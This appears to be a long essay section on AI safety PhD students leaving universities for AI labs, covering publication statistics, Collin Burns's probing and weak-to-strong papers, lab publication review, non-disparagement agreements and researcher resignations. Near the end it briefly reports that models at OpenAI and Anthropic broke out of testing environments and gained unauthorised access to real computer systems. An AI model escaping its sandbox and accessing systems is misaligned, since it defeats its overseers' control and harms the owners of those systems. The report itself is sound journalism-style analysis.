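The economists also asked whether publishing a paper causes a company to hire its author, or whether the people who publish most would have gone to companies anyway. They used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Acceptance is partly luck for borderline papers. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two groups of referees review some of its 2014 submissions, the second group rejected 60 percent of the papers that the first had accepted.

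Miserocchi and colleagues studied people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020 and were not already at a top firm. The sample had 5,826 accepted authors and 11,963 rejected ones. Accepted papers most commonly scored about 6.3 out of 10, and rejected papers about 4. To make the groups comparable, the economists gave more weight to rejected authors who had good scores and whose ages, education and job histories were similar to those of accepted authors, until the averages matched on nearly everything they measured. The only remaining difference was that rejected papers scored 0.38 points lower on average, which might slightly inflate the results.

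An accepted paper raised the author's chance of working at a top firm by 2.9 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two. The economists summarise the effect across their methods as 2 to 6 points. Students and postdocs gained most, with an increase of 9.4 points by the third year. Among them, only men had a lasting increase in jobs at top firms, while women with an accepted paper became more likely to get a tenure-track job. For an advisor, this means that a student's first big success also makes a company more likely to recruit the student.

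Miserocchi and colleagues compared the later publishing of people whose first move was to a top firm with that of people whose first move was to a tenure-track job. After five years, the first group's output had fallen by 57 percent relative to the second's, with AI papers down 46 percent and other computer science papers down 65 percent. Scaled up, this comes to about 1,050 fewer AI papers a year and 1,978 fewer papers in other areas.

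The economists call this estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and treat it with caution. The people heading for top firms were publishing more and more just before they moved. The estimate is too high if they sped up to get hired and would have slowed down anyway, and too low if their output would have kept growing at that pace. It may also be too high because new professors soon have students and usually become authors on their papers, so part of the gap may be the output of a whole group rather than one person.

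People who moved to top firms were about 10 percentage points less likely to publish anything that others cited within three years, but more likely to write an AI paper in the top tenth by citations. This could mean that they did better work with better equipment, or that colleagues at a large company cite one another. The economists plan to check these explanations. They also found that the fall was smallest in language processing, and suggest that companies' computing power and data give them an advantage there. Most of the labs' safety work is on language models, so the average for AI might overstate the fall in published safety research.

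### Why the studies fit these students badly

The most obvious problem is the age of the moves studied. Akcigit and colleagues' comparison of papers stops with moves made in 2018. Miserocchi and colleagues have data up to 2023 but require five years of observations after each move, so their latest move must also be from 2018, before Anthropic existed.

Akcigit and colleagues only include people who had worked in higher education for four years before leaving and then stayed out for four, which would exclude many of the relevant people. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who had spent less than three years at Berkeley, would probably be missing even if the data ran to 2030. The earnings records also omit some PhD stipends. Miserocchi and colleagues know each person's highest degree, but they cannot distinguish a student who withdrew from a PhD with a master's from one who had only ever wanted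 a master's. Their results for students and postdocs combine people who left early with people who finished.

The typical mover in the Census data probably also differed from a student who leaves for a lab, because the mover's pay rose 63 percent and the student's would rise far more.

Neither study separates safety research from the rest of AI, so the effect on safety could be larger or smaller than on the field as a whole. In their conclusion, Akcigit and colleagues suspect that commercial incentives give companies less reason to work on long-term questions of robustness, alignment and safety, which they think suit universities well. Their data don't test this. But a safety team's findings may be less commercially sensitive than a new training method, and a lab has some reason to publish those findings if it wants the public to trust its models.

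### How many safety papers each side publishes

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) gives paper counts from January 2020 to March 2025 for universities, including Stanford and Berkeley, and companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

| | Universities | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and reliability papers | 438 | 255 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,140 | 1,272 |
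| Safety share | 14% | 20% |

Universities published more safety papers in total, but safety made up a larger share of the companies' papers. A student who moves from a university to a company is therefore joining a place where people publish safety research. It is hard to judge each researcher's productivity from these totals without knowing how many people wrote the papers.

"Safety and reliability" here covers eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, policy and governance, and risks that appear after a company releases a model. Papers on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree too readily with users, were mostly classified as alignment. Counting only work on preventing catastrophe would give smaller numbers for both sides and might change the ratio between them.

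The companies' papers were concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, and output in both had accelerated. They published consistently little on policy and governance or on risks after release. Research on the safety of AI agents was notably scarce, though that may have changed since March 2025, now that OpenAI has a team for it. The record suggests that a student interested in what happens to people after a model's release would be more likely to publish on it from a university. A student who works on alignment would study much the same subject at a company.

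*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) defines safety research more narrowly, as research into how to develop AI safely, and sorts each paper into the one category that fits it best. It attributes a paper to a company if the company links to it on its website or the first author lists the company as an affiliation. It excludes unpublished research and anything a company shared in a form other than a paper. It suggests that a company might not publish because the results might help a competitor or because nobody wants to go through the trouble of writing a paper.

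The first-author rule matters for students who move. If a Berkeley student writes a paper with three colleagues at a lab, and the lab doesn't link to it, it counts as a university paper. If she then takes a job at the lab and the same four people write a sequel, the sequel counts as a company paper. Company totals can therefore rise, and university totals fall, without any change in the research. Searching company websites does find safety research that a lab publishes on its own site and never submits anywhere, which Miserocchi and colleagues would miss because they count only papers at 89 conferences.

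### Two papers by Collin Burns

Collin Burns, whose status at Berkeley is unresolved, was first author of a paper at the university and, a year later, of another at OpenAI. The papers address closely related problems, so they offer the best available before-and-after comparison.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) studied whether researchers can identify the knowledge in a model without relying on its answers or on human labels. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one trained to win their approval may produce convincing falsehoods.

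Their method starts with a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes out both answers. It feeds each version to the model and records the internal activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes the text. It then subtracts the average activation for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the difference between the two words doesn't dominate. Finally it trains a small probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true. Call the probability for the "Yes" version p and the one for the "No" version q. The probe learns by making this sum as small as possible:

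(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about one, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. A probe could meet that condition by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the second term is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the terms add up to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, they add up to 0.25. Training uses no human labels for which statements are true.

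The probe averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across ten datasets, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct labels. In one test, the researchers tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of the most affected model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's stayed at about 83 percent. The probe separates true from false answers but doesn't identify which group is true, so the researchers used whichever labelling scored better, which slightly inflates the probe's reported accuracy.

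*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cites work from 2023 showing that, after the yes-no difference is removed, the most prominent remaining pattern in the activations isn't necessarily the model's knowledge. The method's probe might instead find something else that happens to come in opposites.

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, approached the same difficulty from the side of training, with the experiment in which GPT-4 learned from a much weaker model's labels. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

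(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The student is the strong model trained on the weak model's labels, and the ceiling is the same strong model trained on correct labels. If, hypothetically, the weak supervisor scored 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student would have recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

When supervised by a GPT-2-level model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80 percent when the researchers added a term that rewarded it for confident predictions. Results were much worse for predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task closest to how companies train their chatbots. No method worked consistently in all settings. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's own summary, emphasizes the language result, which it describes as eliciting most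 of GPT-4's capabilities.

| | Berkeley, 2022 | OpenAI, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Can a probe find what a model knows without labels? | Can weak supervision bring out a strong model's abilities? |
| Models | Six, including GPT-J and T5, all with public weights | The GPT-4 family, covering a ten-million-fold range of computing power in training |
| Data | Ten public datasets | 22 public language datasets, chess puzzles and internal ChatGPT data |
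| Main result | 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' answers | About half the gap recovered, or nearly 80% with the added term |
| Could a university have run it? | Yes | A smaller version, but not the one with GPT-4 and ChatGPT data |

The last row is less clear-cut than it looks. The OpenAI team says one advantage of its set-up is that it works with any pair of weak and strong models and doesn't need expensive, state-of-the-art ones. The team also released code. A Berkeley group could have posed the question, invented the measure and tested it on open models, but it could not have shown what happens with GPT-4 or ChatGPT's preference data. The poor result on that data was one of the most useful findings. The Berkeley paper also had some outside help from Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, who is thanked in its acknowledgements for experiment suggestions and resources early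 in the project.

According to Burns, both papers were published, the first at ICLR in 2023 and the second at ICML, another leading machine learning conference, in 2024. His list of selected papers includes no later papers, but it may be out of date.

At least part of the Berkeley line of work continued without Burns. The paper had suggested testing the method on models that deliberately lie, extending it beyond yes-no questions and closing the gap to a probe trained on labels. The models and code were public, so anyone could try, and other researchers did find the weakness and propose a repair. It is hard to know what Burns would have done with another two years on it.

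One pair of papers can't show what usually happens, because a student who joined a lab and worked on internal tests would have no second paper to compare with the first.

### Removed, relocated or made possible

A departure can remove work from the published literature, when the student drops a project, nobody finishes it and her work at the lab stays internal. It can move work to the lab, when she keeps publishing on the same question under the lab's name. It can also make new work possible, when she publishes something that nobody could have done from a university, such as tracing how one of Anthropic's commercial models plans an answer. One departure could do all three. Burns's second paper seems mostly to continue the same question under the lab's name, though some of its results seem to have been possible only at a lab.

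The table uses the studies' figures to give a rough estimate of how many papers could be lost. It assumes that a student would publish 2.09 papers a year at a university, the average in the Census study before a move, and that she leaves 2.5 years before she would have graduated. It covers three assumptions about how far her output falls at the lab. The first two come from the economists, and the third is invented to represent a safety team that publishes a lot. The columns differ in what she would have done after graduating. In the first she would have joined the lab anyway, in the second she would have spent ten years as a professor, and in the third she would have had a one-in-five chance of that academic career, which is about the share of the University of California's engineering and computer science doctorates who work at research universities.

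| Fall in papers per year | Joins the lab after graduating | Ten years as a professor | One-in-five chance of the academic career |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 3.4 | 17.0 | 6.1 |
| 46% | 2.4 | 12.0 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 5.2 | 1.9 |

What a student would have done after the PhD matters more than exactly how much their published output falls when they leave. Most would probably have joined a company eventually, so their early departure means the loss of a few papers.

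Even that is likely to be too high, because most of these papers have several authors. Accepted authors in the ICLR study had about four co-authors on average. If five people share the work equally, 3.4 papers amount to less than one paper's worth of her effort, and her co-authors may finish some of the papers without her. The loss would be larger if she came up with the ideas, as first authors often do.

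The university and the lab can both replace a student who leaves, which reduces the effect of her move on published research. Her advisor's next student will eventually publish something too. The lab would have hired somebody else if she had turned it down, and Burns's 11 coauthors might have written something similar to the weak-to-strong paper on their own. So it would be wrong to credit her move with everything she publishes at the lab, or to blame it for every paper the university loses. Her choice barely affects the total if there are many good safety researchers, but if they are scarce, both the lab and her advisor would end up with a much weaker replacement.

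Paper counts also treat all papers as equally useful. A result about GPT-4 that changes how a company trains its next model could be more useful than several results about small models. A negative result that the company doesn't publish may make its own product safer, but it doesn't help other labs, which might make the same mistake.

### Observations that would settle it

Researchers should be able to tell the three effects apart by following the student, her old group and the lab for a few years after she moves.

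| | Her papers | Her old group | The lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removed | Stop, or leave safety | Drops the project | Publishes nothing on the question |
| Relocated | Continue on the same question, with methods open to outsiders | Publishes less on it | Publishes more on it |
| Made possible | Depend on the lab's models or data | Can build on them | Reports results that no outside group matches within a year or two |

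The most convincing comparison would be between students who left and students who had the same offers but stayed. The labs know who turned them down or asked to start later, and could share the numbers without names. If both groups published about as much on safety, departures would be changing where the work is done without reducing how much is published.

Someone could repeat the ICLR study for safety papers alone without the labs' help. They would take the safety submissions from 2022 onwards, compare students whose papers were accepted with students whose similarly scored papers were rejected, and record who joined OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind and whether they had a doctorate by then. They would also need to count what the labs publish on their own websites, which the original study leaves out.

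A new study would need a large sample. In the original study, about 8 percent of the rejected students and postdocs worked at a top firm afterwards. Reliably detecting a rise from 8 to 14 percent takes roughly 400 people in each group, and measuring what the movers then published would take far more, because only a small fraction of each group moves. Too few safety students may submit to one conference, so the study would probably have to cover several years and include NeurIPS and ICML.

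Case histories would take less work. For each known departure, a researcher could list the student's unfinished projects and ask the advisor what became of them. Jenner and Treutlein would be obvious first cases, and each would take perhaps an hour of an advisor's time. The advisor could say which projects were abandoned and which someone else finished, but not what the student had since found at the lab and left unpublished.

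## How free the former students' later work is

A student who joins a lab gives up some control over what she studies and publishes. The lab influences her topics, allocates computing power, reviews her papers, requires her to keep its information confidential and pays her partly in shares. Most of the evidence about how labs use these powers comes from people who resigned, many of them from OpenAI in 2024. Few of them seem to have left a PhD unfinished, so applying their cases to former students is partly guesswork.

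| What the lab controls | What it can prevent | After she resigns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | Work the company doesn't want to pay for | Ends |
| Computing power | Experiments too big for her team's share | Ends, along with her access |
| Publication review | A paper, or particular claims in it | Still applies to results from the lab |
| Confidentiality terms | Telling outsiders what she saw | Usually continue |
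| Non-disparagement terms | Criticism, even of public facts | Can last for life |
| Shares | Nothing directly, but they make leaving expensive | She loses any that haven't vested |

### Topics and computing power

Researchers on a safety team can propose projects, but the company decides whether the team exists. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, days after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced they were leaving. An unnamed source told CNBC that OpenAI moved some of the members to other teams, in an article republished by NBC Los Angeles. Leike had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*.

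Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until he resigned in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). His estimate depends on whose work he counts as AGI safety. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety record but gave no number.

Goldman lists Collin Burns among the departures, which suggests that he had been on OpenAI's staff. His authorship of the weak-to-strong paper could not show that. His inclusion in the list doesn't show whether he has a doctorate or why he left. The team behind the paper no longer existed five months after publishing it. Someone who had left Berkeley to join that team would have had to accept a new assignment, find another employer or try to return to the PhD. A new assignment could still have involved similar work, since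 Kokotajlo said that some of the people who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

OpenAI broke up another team, AGI Readiness, that October. Miles Brundage, who advised the company's leaders on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI, was leaving after more than six years. His economic researchers moved under the company's new chief economist, and the rest of his team joined other teams.

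A company can also keep a team without giving it the means to do its work. The Superalignment team never received the 20 percent of computing power that OpenAI had promised it, according to unnamed sources in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processors, the chips that train and run models, and its budget never came close to 20 percent, according to Quartz's summary of Kahn's reporting. OpenAI had four years to provide the computing power, so a small share in the first ten months doesn't prove that it broke the promise, but the four-year period wouldn't explain why its leaders refused so many requests.

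Access to computing power is one of the best reasons to leave a university for a lab, so a student with an offer should find out how much the safety team gets. A team that has to compete with product launches for chips might be better equipped than a group at Berkeley and still be unable to run the experiment the student left to do.

### Publication review

Researchers at a lab generally need its approval to publish. Reviewers might look for trade secrets, legal risks, information that could help someone misuse a model, or claims that would embarrass the company. They may ask for changes, delay publication or refuse permission.

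In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage gives publication limits as one of several reasons for leaving. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its publications from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication policies and thought some restrictions were reasonable, but the restrictions had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, because he was sure he hadn't entirely succeeded in being impartial about OpenAI. He thought people were right to question policy ideas from a company with money at stake.

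Kokotajlo went further, describing a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Pressure can also come from outside the formal review. Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had rebuked Helen Toner for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner was then on OpenAI's board, so Altman presumably had less power over her than over a newly hired researcher.

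Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack and defend machine learning systems, made similar complaints about Google DeepMind, which he left in March 2025 after seven years. In *Career Update* (2025), he writes that getting papers approved had become considerably harder since he joined. He blames the company's leaders and praises his colleagues and immediate managers. He thinks research on security flaws should be public by default, and that scientific papers shouldn't read like press releases or legal documents. He doesn't publish the details of his complaints, so it's hard to judge how reasonable the company's objections were.

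Carlini says he could publish at DeepMind only because he was willing to force his papers through regardless of the rules, though from the outside he seemed to have no difficulty. A count of DeepMind's papers would include his but would not show how hard he had to fight for them, or how many papers less stubborn colleagues gave up on.

Carlini then moved to Anthropic for a year. He had spent more than 20 hours talking to its staff, from the founders to junior researchers, and concluded that the company publishes safety findings but not its methods for training better models or designing products. He admits that he received some special treatment and doesn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. A student who leaves in the third year probably wouldn't get them, because she has less to bargain with than someone with seven years of well-known papers.

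### Confidentiality and exit terms

Confidentiality terms stop a researcher from revealing what she learned inside a company, while non-disparagement terms can stop her from criticising it even over public facts. Employees typically accept confidentiality terms when they join. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to accept non-disparagement terms as well.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post, reports that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements since at least 2017. The agreements were permanent, and employees who signed also promised not to reveal them. In later years, those who refused risked losing shares they already owned, often worth millions of dollars. The post estimates that more than 500 people might have signed.

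Jacob Hilton, a former employee, said he signed only to avoid losing his vested equity, according to The Decoder. Kokotajlo refused, explaining in a LessWrong discussion that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company. He thought the shares he was giving up were worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had signed on joining.

The news site Vox published the terms in May 2024. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. According to Business Insider, Vox then reported that his signature was on the April 2023 documents that incorporated the company handling OpenAI's equity and gave it wide powers over the shares. An employment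 lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes this as a release for "a majority" of past employees. Kokotajlo kept his shares, worth roughly $2 million, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article.

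OpenAI did not release all former employees on the same terms. Some received an email saying that the company did not intend to enforce the agreement. At least one, who had left before the company issued equity, received an email that ended only the non-disparagement term and a ban on recruiting former colleagues. This person worried that the agreement still barred them from mentioning that it existed, and asked OpenAI for permission before speaking about it. Others may not have asked, so a former employee's silence in 2024 was weak evidence that they had no criticisms.

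In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risks, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. In July, anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to investigate OpenAI's agreements, alleging that employees needed the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators, according to The Star's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). OpenAI replied that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process, according to heise's *OpenAI*, a German news report, but this didn't address the complaint about consent.

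Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to Altman on 1 August, asking whether OpenAI had rewritten the agreements, how many requests it had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose something to federal authorities, and which of those requests it had allowed (Grassley, 2024). The answers would show whether the rule had stopped any employee from making a disclosure.

Non-disparagement terms may not have been the main thing that kept former employees quiet. One who had moved to METR commented on the post about OpenAI's agreements that they had felt unable to share honest criticism of the labs beyond a few trusted people, but not for fear of losing money. They said the biggest obstacle was confidentiality, which covers almost anything a person could only have learned inside. The second was the labs' informal power. A lab can, for instance, become less keen to collaborate with a critic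 or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. The third was researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

If this is right, the 2024 reforms restored only a small part of former employees' freedom. A student who joins OpenAI today should be able to leave without promising never to criticise it, but would still have to keep its secrets. Before accepting a job at any lab, she can ask to see its exit papers, while she has the most bargaining power and nothing to lose by refusing.

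### Shares and resignations

Researchers come to own their shares on a schedule, called vesting, and normally lose any unvested shares when they resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 after four months there. He told Axios that employees must stay six months before any shares vest, so he received none. He said he now has nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.

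Suppose a lab grants a new researcher $1.6 million in shares over four years, with nothing vesting until the end of the sixth month and the rest vesting monthly. If she resigns after four months, she gets no shares, though $200,000 worth would have vested two months later. After the sixth month, she would lose at most one instalment of about $33,000 by leaving just before a vesting date. At the end of the first year she still has $1.2 million to come, or $3.6 million if the company has tripled in value. Another employer might match $1.2 million but is less likely to match $3.6 million, so a lab's success can make it harder to leave even if its terms never change. These numbers are invented, but the six-month wait is the one Coxon described.

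Vested shares can influence a former employee for years. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. In his announcement he criticised both companies for "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). His shareholding is an unlikely explanation for that criticism. The former OpenAI employee at METR sold all of their OpenAI shares to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest with METR's work. They would have sold sooner, but OpenAI allowed sales only occasionally and wouldn't let them donate the shares or give them to a colleague.

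Coxon also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. His resignation is therefore stronger evidence of what a well-informed employee feared than of what Anthropic had done.

Mrinank Sharma's resignation is harder to interpret. Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left on 9 February 2026. His public letter warned that "the world is in peril" and said that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He gave no specific reason for leaving. Confidentiality might explain this, or he might not have wanted to criticise his colleagues. Confidentiality doesn't always prevent a clear explanation, though. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week and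 explained in the *New York Times* that she objected to the company's advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users.

### Criticism by people who stay

A fair account needs evidence about people who stay as well as those who resign in protest. Protest resignations are easy to find, but people rarely write about being content with their freedom.

Some employees criticise the labs publicly without leaving. Two people who still worked at Anthropic replied to Coxon's announcement in agreement. In July 2026 staff at the labs signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing with a group is probably safer than criticising an employer alone, since punishing the signatories would attract attention.

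The labs also publish findings that make their own models look bad. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards. These announcements are limited evidence of openness, because the systems belonged to other organisations, which could have revealed the break-ins themselves. A better test is whether a lab publishes results that outsiders could not discover, such as a failed safety test on an unreleased model.

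Not everyone who left thinks others should. Brundage wrote that in most cases people should work at OpenAI, and that working there on safety is particularly worthwhile. Kokotajlo didn't regret joining, although he wished he had left sooner. But he warned about groupthink. He said that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most colleagues think and on their incentives, so it isn't surprising when a company concludes that winning the race would be good for humanity. A new employee in her mid-twenties might adopt that view even if nobody restricts what she says. This kind of influence is the hardest to detect, even for her, and she could still be right to agree with her colleagues.

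### Universities have funders

A researcher who stays at Berkeley or Stanford is also subject to outside influence. Companies including OpenAI and Google fund some university research, and a professor who hopes for more of this funding has a reason to soften criticism of them. It's unclear how often this affects what researchers write.

Foundations and wealthy donors have preferences too. Critics of the AI safety field, including the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, think it exaggerates the threat to humanity. They also object that much of the work comes from researchers whose funders have ties to effective altruism, Goldman reports. The critics use this to argue against the field's conclusions, though biased funders can still be right. But if a few donors share the same priorities, a student whose work contradicts those priorities may struggle to fund it, and several groups could lose money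 at once if the donors change their minds.

An employer can turn down a project and can also block publication of the finished work. A funder chooses which projects to support and can refuse the next grant, but it usually has less power over finished work because research universities generally don't accept grants that let a sponsor veto a paper. A student with an inconvenient result can therefore normally publish it.

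The labs have more direct power over university research through access to their models. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, only the most safety-conscious labs and the UK government's AI Security Institute currently have access to models above a certain level of danger. A Berkeley group that wanted to study one would need permission, and might worry that harsh criticism would end its access. The group could criticize a model with public weights without that worry.

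### The argument for staying out

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar, an economist at Stanford, and Kevin Frazier, who works on law at the University of Texas, defend their decision to stay at universities. They argue that AI expertise is increasingly concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower". Lab staff use models that are months ahead of public models. The median OpenAI researcher has AI agents that do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. As professors and students leave for the labs, society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

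One student's departure hardly changes how much a government can learn from universities, but a few hundred departures might. A student who cares about this has to weigh her small contribution to the public's expertise against what she could learn and do at the lab.

Chandar and Frazier's evidence also supports the opposite decision. If the labs' researchers see the newest models months earlier, a person outside the labs will know less about what she is trying to govern. In 2024, Brundage decided that enough information was public and that there was no large gap between what the labs had and what anyone could use. Chandar and Frazier describe a more important gap two years later, so his reasoning may not hold today, particularly for work on unreleased models.

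Independence also matters more for some subjects than for others. Brundage thought that policy research was better done outside the labs more often than safety and security research was. That seems right, because a lab has an obvious conflict of interest when it advises on how to regulate labs, and few readers can check its advice. By contrast, other researchers can test whether a new method for interpreting a model's internal computations works, regardless of who employed its inventor. Most of the students who leave for safety teams do technical work, so the argument for staying outside the labs is weaker for them, except when their results reflect badly on their employer's model.

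### What the missing degree adds

No one seems to have studied whether researchers without doctorates criticise their employers less, or face worse consequences when they do, but both are plausible. A researcher who objects to what her employer is doing can resign more easily if she has another job to go to. A professorship would probably leave her freest to criticise the labs, but it normally requires a doctorate. Without one, she would depend on other labs, non-profits and government bodies for work, and might be more careful not to offend any of them.

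Carlini's experience suggests that losing this option may not matter much. He had a doctorate, an excellent publication record and serious disagreements with his employer, yet he only briefly considered applying for a faculty job before choosing another lab. He wanted to influence frontier models before their release, and he thought he was better at technical work than at advising. He could also leave Anthropic after two months without harming anyone, whereas he would have felt obliged to give a university two or three years. None of these reasons depends on qualifications, and a student who left early, with less practice at advising, might find them even more convincing.

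Kokotajlo's case supports the same conclusion. *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, another copy of the encyclopaedia article, describes him as a former philosophy PhD candidate at the University of North Carolina and mentions no doctorate. Yet he took a bigger financial risk than most of his former colleagues to be able to criticise OpenAI, and he now leads the AI Futures Project. He isn't typical, though. The publicity around his resignation probably helped him, and a non-profit that makes forecasts may care less about degrees than a computer science department does.

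How much someone risks by dissenting probably depends more on how established she is than on whether she has a degree. A fifth-year student with several well-known papers could find another job in weeks. A second-year student may have one paper, no savings and a reference from the manager she is about to criticise. If she resigns in her first few months, she may also leave without shares, and unlike Coxon she won't own any from a previous employer. An international student might also have to find a new visa sponsor quickly. Most of this also applies to new graduates, though they would have had longer to build a reputation.

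The degree matters more to a former student who would like to return to academia. She may be able to resume the PhD within a few years, but only if a professor wants to take her on, and people who move to companies tend to publish much less. After four years at a lab, she could have done excellent research that no admissions or hiring committee can read. Publication review can therefore limit her freedom even after she leaves the lab, because every paper it holds back weakens her case for a university post. This harms her more than it would a researcher with a doctorate, because she has little besides her publications to show a university.
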